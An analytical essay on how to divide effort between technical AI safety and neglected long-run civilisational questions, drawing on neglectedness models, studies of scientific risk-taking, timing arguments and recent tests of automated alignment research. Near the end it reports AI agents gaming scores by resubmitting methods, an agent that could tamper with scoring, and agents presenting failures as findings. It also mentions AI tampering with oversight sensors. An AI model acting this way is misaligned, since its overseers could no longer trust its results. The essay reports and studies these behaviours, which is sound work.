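The critics are right that headcount adds nothing once you have a good estimate of what one more person would achieve. Headcount is useful mainly for making that estimate. But a project's quality alone doesn't show whether other people would do it anyway. If five think tanks already plan to study how AI affects the loyalty of armies, a sixth study may change little, even if the subject is important and the study is good. In the model with a deadline, W includes information about whether others would do the project anyway.

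Headcount is also more useful as a first filter than as a final score. Someone choosing among hundreds of subjects can't examine the projects in each, but she can use low headcounts to find subjects where easy opportunities may remain. The researcher with two offers can look at the actual projects and ask who else would do them, so the headcounts should have little further influence on her choice.

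### What to measure in place of headcount

The most useful number would be a forecast of how much effort each field will have received by the time the relevant decisions become hard to reverse. Announced grants, planned hires and the number of students in training are a better basis for this forecast than current staff lists. It should be a range, because a small chance that almost nobody joins a field can account for much of the value of an extra person.

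A funder could record past effort on a question by estimating the person-years spent on each main approach and noting why people stopped. This would show whether 60 person-years went into ten serious attempts or one, and whether an abandoned idea deserves another look now that the alternatives have also failed.

To find the bottleneck, the funder could compare the vacancies that organisations can't fill with the good proposals that nobody has funded. Unfilled vacancies suggest that a suitable person would add more than another grant, whereas unfunded proposals suggest that a grant would add more. A group that still lacks basic data or shared concepts may need several people at once, in which case one hire or one small grant wouldn't help much.

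The researcher can get some of this information by asking each of her two prospective employers what it would do if she declined, and how long somebody else would take to finish the same project. If the technical team already has another strong candidate, accepting its offer may add only the difference between her contribution and that candidate's. If the small group would drop the project for five years, she should find out whether the work would still be useful after that delay.

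## Why hard problems stay uncrowded

If the small group would drop its project without her, the researcher should ask why nobody else is available to do it. Capable people might be able to make progress but avoid the question because the work is slow, unfamiliar or bad for a career, which would be a reason to join. Or they may have already looked at it, decided that progress was impossible and gone elsewhere, in which case she has a reason to stay away. Either explanation could produce a field of about 38 people.

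If a problem is uncrowded because people avoid it even though they could solve it, there should be few serious past attempts, and newcomers with suitable skills and secure funding should find useful work. If it is uncrowded because people left when they could not make progress, there should be a record of able people failing, and new money should mostly pay for more failures or for easier work under the same name.

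### What a small headcount is evidence of

Like 80,000 Hours, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum treats neglect as a good sign only if its cause is unrelated to the problem's importance or tractability. One such cause is people's tendency to ignore small, uncertain risks, although this kind of neglect can end quickly once a danger becomes visible, as it did with climate change and AI. The contributor is more suspicious of neglect in areas such as international conflict and institutional decision-making. Political scientists and economists would gain professionally from making progress on these problems, and governments would benefit from the results, so if the problems remain neglected, they are probably intractable.

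This argument counts against some long-run civilisational questions. A political scientist who found a reliable general method of preventing coups would be rewarded for it with or without AI, so the lack of one is evidence that none exists. But few journals or ministries have had any reason to reward research on how citizens could keep their influence once nobody needs their labour, so the lack of an answer there is weaker evidence. Neglect can also sustain itself. Researchers can have respectable careers working on climate change without solving it, but this is much harder with a problem their colleagues don't recognise, which is probably one reason the obscure problems that worry Dai attract so few people.

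A small headcount is evidence that a question is intractable only to the extent that people are more likely to avoid the question when progress is impossible. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% chance that people could make progress on it. If others would be equally likely to avoid it whether or not progress was possible, she should stay at 50%. If a field this small is three times as likely when progress is impossible as when it is possible, she should lower her estimate to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

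That halves the value of joining, but with logarithmic returns the smaller field starts with a sixteenfold advantage. This advantage would disappear only if such a small field were 31 times as likely when progress is impossible as when it is possible. If she already allowed for this evidence when she chose a chance of success in the model of unknown difficulty, she should not count it again here.

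### Wentworth's two models

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argues that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

His main explanation is selection. For example, two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, might each receive a short grant. Alice studies eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and gets some small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying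 him. They can easily see that he has produced something, even though it is hard for anyone to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely. If this happens often enough, most people left in the field will be doing easy work, even if none of them is lazy or dishonest.

Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build AGI first also needs a safety strategy. If one respected thinker says that safety is incompatible with racing and another's views allow some racing, the executive will adopt the second thinker's views, or a version of them that allows even more.

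Wentworth adds a second model because even newcomers, whom selection has not yet had time to affect, tend to drift towards easy work. A third researcher, Carol, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. People might then never detect the fault, and so could not learn from it by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether anyone could do without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and flinches back to something easier. Afterwards she may say that the easier version is useful progress, or that near-future AI will solve the harder one. Wentworth expects that if someone refuted one of these reasons, she would find another. Most often, though, he thinks she never asks whether the easier work helps, because the people around her treat it as useful.

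The flinching model is hard to test because any defence a researcher offers could be a rationalisation. Wentworth concedes that he is speculating about other people's thinking and that they would find it unfair. One commenter doubted that the flinch happens, since the field rewards people who point out new difficulties. They thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the central problem. Another replied that five years earlier people had openly admitted that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. The second commenter expected the field to solve the hard problems eventually by working through easier ones, but feared that this would take far too long.

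The selection model requires less guesswork about motives. A funder could check whether people with tangible outputs get their grants renewed more often than people who spend the same time on harder questions. Wentworth acknowledges that the model would apply even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The model can explain why a field fills up with easy work, but showing that this work is less valuable requires a separate argument.

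Wentworth criticises work within alignment, so the distinction between easy and hard problems is not the same as the one between loss-of-control work and long-run questions. Alice leaves a technical problem and finds governance more tractable. Very few people work on agent foundations, which is consistent with Wentworth's view that researchers leave theoretical problems for more productive ones. Research on institutions could also divide into easy and hard problems. Someone drafting procurement rules against coups will have a document within months, while someone asking what could replace citizens' economic leverage may have nothing to show after two years. A funder who moved money from control to institutions could therefore end up paying for another set of easy projects.

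### Leaving the hard part to another institution

People who study institutions can also avoid a hard problem by assuming that some other institution will deal with it. An economist may leave the distribution of AI's profits to governments. A political scientist may then assume that citizens will use aligned AI to keep governments honest. An engineer asked to build that AI may say that the government should decide whose interests it serves. Each can do competent work while nobody studies whether the whole arrangement would work.

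The debate about gradual disempowerment includes several arguments of this sort. Some critics expected shareholders to keep control of AI-run companies, which assumes that courts will enforce shareholders' rights. Others expected people to ask an aligned AI how to keep their power, which assumes that companies will let ordinary people use AI against the companies' own interests. Jan Kulveit and colleagues warned that a remedy in one institution can put more strain on another, and their warning applies to these answers too.

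Leaving a problem to another institution is sensible if that institution can solve it and has a reason to. Critics of gradual disempowerment may have thought carefully and concluded that this is the case, so their replies don't prove that they were avoiding a hard problem. Whether they are right about the institution is easier to check than their motive. For example, someone who expects courts to protect shareholders can ask whether any court has considered companies without human managers, and who would enforce its decision if AI systems had replaced the police.

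### When people have looked and left

Alice studied the problem seriously, made no progress and left, so from outside she looks just like someone who has shown that it is intractable. Wentworth instead thinks the problem needs more technical skill than she has. He blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which mostly attract ordinary undergraduates in science and engineering. He thinks the work takes roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and says that physicists who grasp the hard problems tend to see immediately where to start.

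The next table uses illustrative numbers to show how much this matters. It starts from a 50% chance that a problem is tractable, and assumes that attempts are independent and that they all fail if the problem is intractable.

| Failed attempts | Chance that the problem is tractable, if each attempt had a 30% chance of finding traction | The same, if each attempt had a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 49% |
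| 3 | 26% | 46% |
| 10 | 3% | 37% |

Ten failures by well-prepared people are enough to cancel a sixteenfold advantage in headcount, but the same number by people like Alice hardly matters. Failures also count for less if the attempts all follow the same idea, because one mistake can then explain them all.

By this reasoning, the evidence of intractability is much stronger for some long-run questions than for others. Able philosophers have long failed to agree on the foundations of ethics, which supports Dickens's pessimism about that subject. But hardly anyone has seriously tried to design political institutions for an economy without human labour. That problem may still be intractable, but the small number of people working on it is poor evidence that it is.

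People disagree even about whether anyone has tried agent foundations. In the discussion of *What just happened*, Richard Ngo's 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, one commenter thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, and another had the impression that not much had come out of the field. A defender answered that only a few academics and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had come close to trying, with far less effort than others had put into improving deep learning.

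Another defender pointed out that motion and life also looked too messy for simple theories before Newton and Darwin. A subject that nobody understands yet is hard to tell apart from one that really is messy. This is a fair warning against giving up early, but both examples are successes. The same defender accepted that some fields have stayed complicated, and their early theorists would have found the comparison with Newton just as encouraging.

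### How scientists choose problems

Studies of other sciences give some evidence of how people choose between safe and risky work. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) analysed about 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical articles that mentioned at least two chemicals. They treated chemicals in the same abstract as linked, then classified the links published from 1983 to 2008. About 86% of these links were already known, 12% connected two known chemicals for the first time, and 2% involved a new chemical.

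Those shares hardly changed, even though the number of unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 by 2008. Most of the unexplored links were probably worthless, but Foster and colleagues doubt that this fully explains why scientists kept returning to known ones.

Scientists also had a reason to choose safe projects. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for articles with a new link and 12.90 for articles with a new chemical. Failed projects leave no article, so the data do not include success rates. But given these averages, a project seeking a new link earns as many expected citations as a safe one only if it is at least 76% as likely to succeed (8.38/11.00), and a project seeking a new chemical only if it is at least 65% as likely. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are probably lower. Winners of 137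 scientific prizes published novel work unusually often, so hope of exceptional recognition may explain why anyone takes the risk.

This finding fits both the avoidance explanation and the other one. If citations measured value accurately and risky projects earned fewer of them on average, scientists who avoided those projects would be making the right choice for society. Avoidance is wasteful only if a breakthrough is worth much more to society than the extra citations are to its author. That seems likely for a chemical that leads to an important drug, but the citation data cannot establish it.

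Few researchers seem to move far from their old subjects, even when there are opportunities elsewhere. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017), the larger the change of topic over a career, the smaller the share of scientists who make it. A new question may therefore stay uncrowded for years because the people who could answer it trained for something else. According to saulius's *A cause can be too neglected*, a newcomer may also have no earlier research to build on, as with the welfare of animals that people use as bait or feed to pet snakes.

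### Whether patient funding changes the choice

If researchers avoid hard problems because they fear failure, funders who tolerate failure should be able to change what researchers work on. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested this in the life sciences by comparing two American funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funded a specific project for three to five years and was unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chose people instead of projects, typically supported them for at least two five-year terms, and reviewed the first term leniently. Researchers it dropped still received two more years of funding.

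The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who worked in similar fields and depended mainly on ordinary grants. Azoulay and colleagues removed people with no good match, weighted the remaining prizewinners to resemble the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed.

The study's preferred estimate is that HHMI appointment increased the number of articles scientists published by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the top 1% by citations. HHMI scientists also published 35% more articles that did worse than any of their earlier work, and their research topics changed more. This pattern is what we would expect if secure funding led scientists to take risks, and it is harder to explain if HHMI merely picked scientists who were about to succeed anyway. The groups' results began to diverge only four or five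 years after appointment.

The scientists were not randomly assigned to funders, so HHMI's judges may still have spotted promise that the statistics did not capture. HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets, and they published no more articles per dollar than the other scientists. Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether the programme would work at a larger scale, since HHMI appoints only exceptionally promising people.

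In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007. Expert reviewers had judged a tractable problem to be almost hopeless. But people rarely tell stories about projects that reviewers correctly rejected, so this case does not show how often such judgements are wrong.

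### A field without agreed measures of success

These results carry over only partly to long-run civilisational questions. The pressure to publish reliably is probably at least as strong there, because a young researcher with nothing to publish after two years cannot even point to a failed experiment. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) describes one innovative strategy as choosing an underdeveloped topic that lacks consensus. That description fits research on post-labour institutions better than the idea of a new chemical link does. But both of the larger studies measure success by citations, which in a field of a few dozen people may show little more than which colleagues know one another.

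HHMI could be lenient at first because its second review was stricter. It ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second, and scientists with better results had clearly better chances of renewal only at the second review. Capecchi, too, could eventually show his reviewers that the method worked. A funder of institutional theory may be unable to tell after ten years whether a researcher has been patient or merely unproductive. Lenient funding would keep people in the field, including those who were getting nowhere.

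Choosing people by their record in a neighbouring subject would reduce this problem. A funder could support historians of coups or economists of automation whose earlier work had survived criticism, and give them several years to work on AI. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), Evans, who worked on the study of chemical links, suggests that funders either support individuals rather than projects, so that researchers can spread risk across their own work, or reward groups. The small group could spread risk in a similar way by giving the researcher a project with a definite product, such as a study of past constitutions, alongside the question that may lead nowhere.

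### Telling the two explanations apart

A researcher can start by asking who has worked on the question before and why they stopped. Their account is evidence of intractability if they can name the step that failed and explain why two other approaches failed at the same point, but not if they left because a grant ended or a technology company offered a better salary. If nobody has tried, the researcher can ask people in neighbouring disciplines whether they considered the question and rejected it. An economist's decision to reject the question after a month's thought is stronger evidence than the absence of work by many economists who had never heard of it.

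Reports of progress need to be read with more care, since the people still in a small field are mostly those who think they are getting somewhere. In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, a defender of agent foundations granted that most people don't expect it to produce a theory as powerful as expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. The defender argued that the field's leading researchers do expect this, because they can see the path most clearly. They may well be right, but researchers who looked for that path without finding it are likely to have left. The leading researchers' confidence would be more persuasive if several of them independently named the same next step, said how long it should take, and then completed it.

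Results that outsiders accept are better evidence, provided the outsiders are judging whether the results help with the problem. One commenter who contributed an early result to agent foundations called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but saw little connection with aligning the AI systems that companies now build. Mathematicians can confirm that a theorem is true without knowing whether it will make any AI system safer. Likewise, a political scientist might accept a history of how oil wealth weakened voters' influence and still doubt that it shows how to protect voters from AI. It would be stronger evidence if legislators or scholars who don't share the field's assumptions used its results to change a law or a research design.

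New funding offers the most direct test, but only if someone records what the recipients work on. Technical AI safety roughly doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, while agent foundations remained tiny. Wentworth would attribute that to selection, while a sceptic would say newcomers could see that the theory was going nowhere. A grant programme could test these explanations by paying well-qualified people to stay with one hard question and protecting their salaries if they fail. If most of them still moved to easier questions, or stayed without producing anything others could use, the sceptic's explanation would become more likely. Judging by the HHMI scientists, though, the results might take four or five years to appear, which is about half the time available to anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years.

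## Whether the long-run questions can wait or be handed to AI systems

A grant programme on the long-run questions that takes five years to show results is a poor investment if people could get the same answers far more easily in the sixth year. By then they may know much more about what very capable AI is like, or be able to ask it for help. Both possibilities are reasons to postpone the work, except where somebody will make the relevant decision before the help arrives.

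### When to do which kind of work

In a 2014 essay, Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on existential risk. His main reason for waiting was that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem he called nearsightedness. Somebody might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that regulation mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

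Other work is worth more if people start early. One kind is what Ord calls course setting, or finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction. Training and better organisation also bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. Growth can matter even more, since he thought an hour spent recruiting early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has what he calls serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before. He was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

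Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. That decade is now over, and he was relying on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Someone who now expects transformative AI within ten years can see the danger more clearly than Ord could, and new recruits have less time to become useful, so that person has much less reason to follow his advice to postpone direct research.

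Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to work directly on dangers that may come early, even if they probably won't. He assumes that nobody knows when the danger will come, that extra work has diminishing returns, and that more people will join the field over time. If the danger comes early, only today's few researchers will have had time to prepare for it, so each person's contribution counts for more. If it comes late, people who join the field later can also help.

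He compares work aimed at human-level AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at its arriving 20 to 70 years away. With roughly logarithmic returns, the ratio of their values is

value for soon / value for later = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how useful today's work would be in it, and r is the total effort people will have spent by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on the less likely scenario is about three times as valuable. But he had only five to eight estimates of each ratio, and the estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30.

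His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a field 1% larger today stays 1% larger. The ratio is then the relative probability multiplied by the ratio of past effort on the two scenarios. The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which puts the later scenario ahead. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the models and concluded only weakly in favour of preparing for early arrival. However, he counted arrival up to 2035 as "soon", and many people now consider that scenario much more likely than his colleagues did.

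A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which carries a copy of Ord's Global Priorities Project essay, objected to a similar argument, saying that starting early should gain nothing overall because whoever does the easy work first leaves only harder work for others. That is correct if everyone knows when AI will arrive. But if it could arrive in either 10 years or 50, work done now helps in both cases, while work done in year 30 is useless if AI arrives in year 10.

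### Applying the timing arguments to the two fields

Suppose there is a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives in five years and a 70% chance that it arrives in twenty. Suppose also that today's work is equally useful in either scenario. The technical field starts with 3,000 person-years of past work and 600 people, and the civilisational field starts with 60 person-years and 38 people. Both stay the same size for five years and then grow. The totals for year 20 are invented.

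| | Technical field | Civilisational field |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-years by year 5 | 6,000 | 250 |
| Total person-years by year 20 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| Value of work for early arrival, relative to work for late arrival | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Preparing for early arrival is better in both fields, but the advantage is twice as large in the civilisational one, which has more of its growth still to come. Someone who studies institutions should therefore be especially interested in questions that could become urgent within five years, such as who commands an automated army. The question of how to govern other star systems can probably wait longer, and today's researchers have a much less clear idea of what a good answer would involve.

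Ord's argument for growth supports the opposite conclusion. If recruiting helps only in the late scenario, it beats direct work for the early one when each hour of recruiting produces more than 4.3 hours of later work in the civilisational field, or 2.1 in the technical field. Ord's hundredfold return would far exceed both thresholds, but a conference whose participants mostly go back to their old subjects would meet neither. A field of 38 people therefore has good reasons both to recruit and to answer urgent questions, but it can't use the same hours for both.

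Researchers may also avoid the early scenario for a bad reason. Cotton-Barratt points out that people hate to look silly, and that anyone who prepares for an unlikely early arrival will usually seem to have wasted their time. For example, a lawyer who spends three years drafting emergency rules for automated soldiers may get little credit if no army has any by then.

### The argument for delegation

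One of Ord's reasons for waiting is that people may later have tools that make the work easier, and AI may become the most powerful of these tools. Delegating a question to AI means leaving it for more capable AI systems to answer later, or to help people answer.

A commenter on Dickens's essay about post-alignment problems argued that if humans can solve these problems, human-level AI can solve them too. Another argued that people should concentrate on alignment now, because an autonomous superintelligence with adequate values would probably deal with the other problems, and nobody could do anything about them if it were badly misaligned.

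AI systems would also do this research much faster. Thirty-eight people working for five years do 190 person-years of research. AI systems equivalent to 10,000 researchers would do that much in about a week. If nobody makes an irreversible decision in the meantime, and the AI systems do the work equally well, five years of human effort brings the answers forward by about a week.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for many projects. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for promising drugs by hand makes a difference only until then. They also think most preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that alters people's preferences can wait, though they would like a few people to develop expertise now.

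The argument depends on what "aligned" means. Dickens distinguishes an AI that works out what is ethical and acts on it from an AI that does what people want. He thinks almost everyone working on alignment is trying to build the second kind. Such a system could give a government an excellent account of what it owes digital minds, and the government could ignore it. Dickens's example is factory farming, which continues even though, he says, nearly all moral philosophers consider it wrong.

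### Decisions that come before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse first reply that some dangers will arrive before AI can manage them. A group of people could use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. This is probably easier than a takeover by AI alone, because the group would start with money, offices and perhaps soldiers. If the group succeeded, it would also control the superintelligence that others had hoped to consult about the long-run questions.

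Other opportunities may close early even if the danger comes late. Governments are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. Machine-learning researchers could refuse to work for companies that cross agreed lines, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs. Politicians and chief executives often stay in office for years, so the people chosen today may still be in charge when superintelligence arrives. Forethought says that improving slow-moving institutions is feasible only if people start before an intelligence explosion.

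Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain the most power from AI. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it developed superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Similarly, almost everyone within a country might now support a law against any small group taking complete control, but the people who stood to gain from AI would resist it later.

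This is a strong argument for negotiating early, provided the winner will have to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such commitments credible is very hard, and suggest that AI could help. But if enforcing the agreement requires superintelligence, the parties have to trust whoever builds it first.

People can also postpone some decisions deliberately. Countries could agree not to send settlement missions beyond the solar system for now, then use superintelligence to work out how to share other star systems. It is sensible to delegate that question, but somebody has to negotiate the delay first.

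Even good advice from AI may reach governments late. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to hand over work to AI much faster than governments will, because governments worry more about data privacy, procurement and the legitimacy of giving political power to machines. Governments could already listen to impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology. Officials could prepare now by changing procurement rules and training staff to use AI, neither of which requires a breakthrough in political philosophy.

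Before anyone relies on an AI adviser, developers also need to decide how it should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the AI be that it is unconstitutional before refusing? Letting the AI decide this would be circular, because the answer determines whether its advice and actions are safe to rely on.

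These replies give good reasons to deal early with coups, treaties and the conduct of AI advisers. They give much less reason to work out the foundations of ethics in the next five years, unless somebody is about to make a permanent decision that depends on them. Several of the early tasks need diplomats, lawyers and civil servants more than researchers.

### Whether AI will be good enough at philosophy

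Dai has some hope that future AI advisers will understand the hidden problems he has struggled to explain to people. But many of those problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy. He worries that developers may not be able to improve AI's philosophical ability much in the time available, and that they could more easily make it *seem* improved, which would give people false confidence.

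A mathematician can check an AI's proof line by line, but if an AI offers a new theory of which minds can suffer, philosophers may find it brilliant and still disagree about whether it is true. Training the AI on their approval might make its arguments more persuasive without making them sounder. Dai therefore prefers to stop or pause AI development and treats better AI philosophy as part of a fallback plan. He thinks people will have to solve this problem eventually, but would rather they did so after learning more about how philosophical reasoning works.

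One of Dai's readers was unsure whether developers could make AI better at philosophy faster than they improved its other abilities, because philosophy depends on reasoning precisely, noticing confusion and turning it into useful questions, and these skills are close to general intelligence. If so, AI may become good at philosophy without special effort, but developers will find it hard to get a wise adviser that isn't also very capable at everything else.

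Dickens expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research. If he is right, AI will start to improve itself rapidly before it can solve the philosophical problems. The commenter who expected human-level AI to solve whatever humans can solve also thought that very powerful AI would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are now. That is true if "human-level" means matching people at everything, but an AI could be far better than people at designing its successor while still mediocre at philosophy.

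How much this order matters depends on how long the gap lasts and what people do during it. If AI improved extremely fast, it might become an excellent philosopher a few months after it became an excellent AI researcher. That gap would be harmless if governments made no permanent decisions during it, but they may be under the most pressure to make them then.

Dickens considers two plans that use AI. In the first, developers build human-level assistants, stop before AI becomes superintelligent, and use the assistants to work on the remaining problems. Since this plan depends on stopping in time, he says that anyone who favours it should prepare for a pause now. It could help to agree in advance, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

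Dickens thought the first plan would not reduce the risk of misalignment, because the assistants themselves would have to be sufficiently aligned. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people have better methods for controlling human-level systems than superintelligent ones, and much better evidence that those methods work. In a version of the plan without a pause, people would have to solve everything after useful assistants arrived and before AI controlled the future. Dickens thought this could succeed only if the problems were much easier than they look.

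The second plan is to steer superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. Dickens knew of nobody working on this full time. Researchers would have to train an AI on philosophy without being able to judge its answers reliably, get it to act on the correct answers, and persuade companies to use the method even if it required a very different kind of training. He finds this plan less promising than a pause.

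### What AI could do on safety problems with a score

By 2026, AI agents could do some safety research well when a computer could score the results. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an agent had reduced faults such as political bias in language models with minimal human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addresses a harder problem, how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic says they outperformed human researchers. The agents still had a score to improve, the trained model's performance.

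The most detailed test comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. They were not allowed to use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

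For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the agents had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so a method that greatly improved results on two tests but left a third unchanged scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

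For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

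This comparison favours the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so probably owed something to luck. Two of the study's authors work at Anthropic, which makes the model they tested. In a result that doesn't depend on this comparison, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour.

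In a test closer to a company's real work, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten faults, so it can't show that the model was nearly as safe overall.

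Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In about two-thirds of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became the reported method for any fault. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

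### What happened without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, but gave it questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its output.

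They rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had found the relevant literature, repaired broken software and run hundreds of experiments almost without help. They had also suggested sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had started with. But the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One agent planned to explore for about two days but settled on an approach after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

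The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but developers have since released more capable models. Forecasts also deserve some caution, because nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering before the experiment wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

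AI reviewers might help future agents improve quickly. If they can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their judgements as a training signal, and open-ended research would become more like the problems in Chen and colleagues' study. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish that reviewers are this reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

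Neither study tested philosophy or political strategy, though researchers could adapt Kirgis and colleagues' method to do so. Forethought, for example, could give an agent the question behind an unpublished paper on AI-enabled coups and ask the paper's authors to review the answer. They could judge whether it missed an obvious way to seize power. On the moral status of digital minds, however, a rejection might show only that the reviewers held a different theory. Reviewers who disagreed with one another would provide a better test, especially if they could agree on which arguments were bad.

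### What this means for dividing effort

If AI first takes over research that is easy to check, human effort should be worth relatively more on questions that are hard to check. How much more depends on whether the AI researchers need people to supervise them. The multiples below assume the same 600 and 38 people, logarithmic returns, everything else equal, and AI that does nine times as much work as the people do wherever it contributes. Each multiple is the value of an extra person in the civilisational field relative to an extra person in the technical field.

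| What AI contributes | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Nothing in either field | 16 |
| Technical work that needs no human supervision | 158 |
| Technical work in proportion to the people supervising it | 16 |
| The same proportion of unsupervised work in both fields | 16 |

In the second row, the new technical researcher adds one unit of work to a total of 6,000. In the third, she also enables nine units of AI work, so she adds ten units to the same 6,000. This is the same proportional increase as adding one person to 600. Automated safety research therefore strengthens the case for moving people to institutions only if the AI can do the research without them.

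In 2026, AI agents could not do safety research entirely without people. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests, agents to search for methods that do well on them, and people to refine those methods. When agents trained a model against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so somebody had to supply several good tests for each fault, and new faults have none. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, which would make each experiment much slower than the half-hour training runs in the study.

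Problems that are hard to measure need a different kind of supervision. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automating research on such problems can be dangerous, because people may not notice the AI's mistakes. Agent foundations and the supervision of superhuman systems will probably need skilled people for longer than reducing sycophancy will. Some of the work that becomes relatively more valuable is therefore still loss-of-control work.

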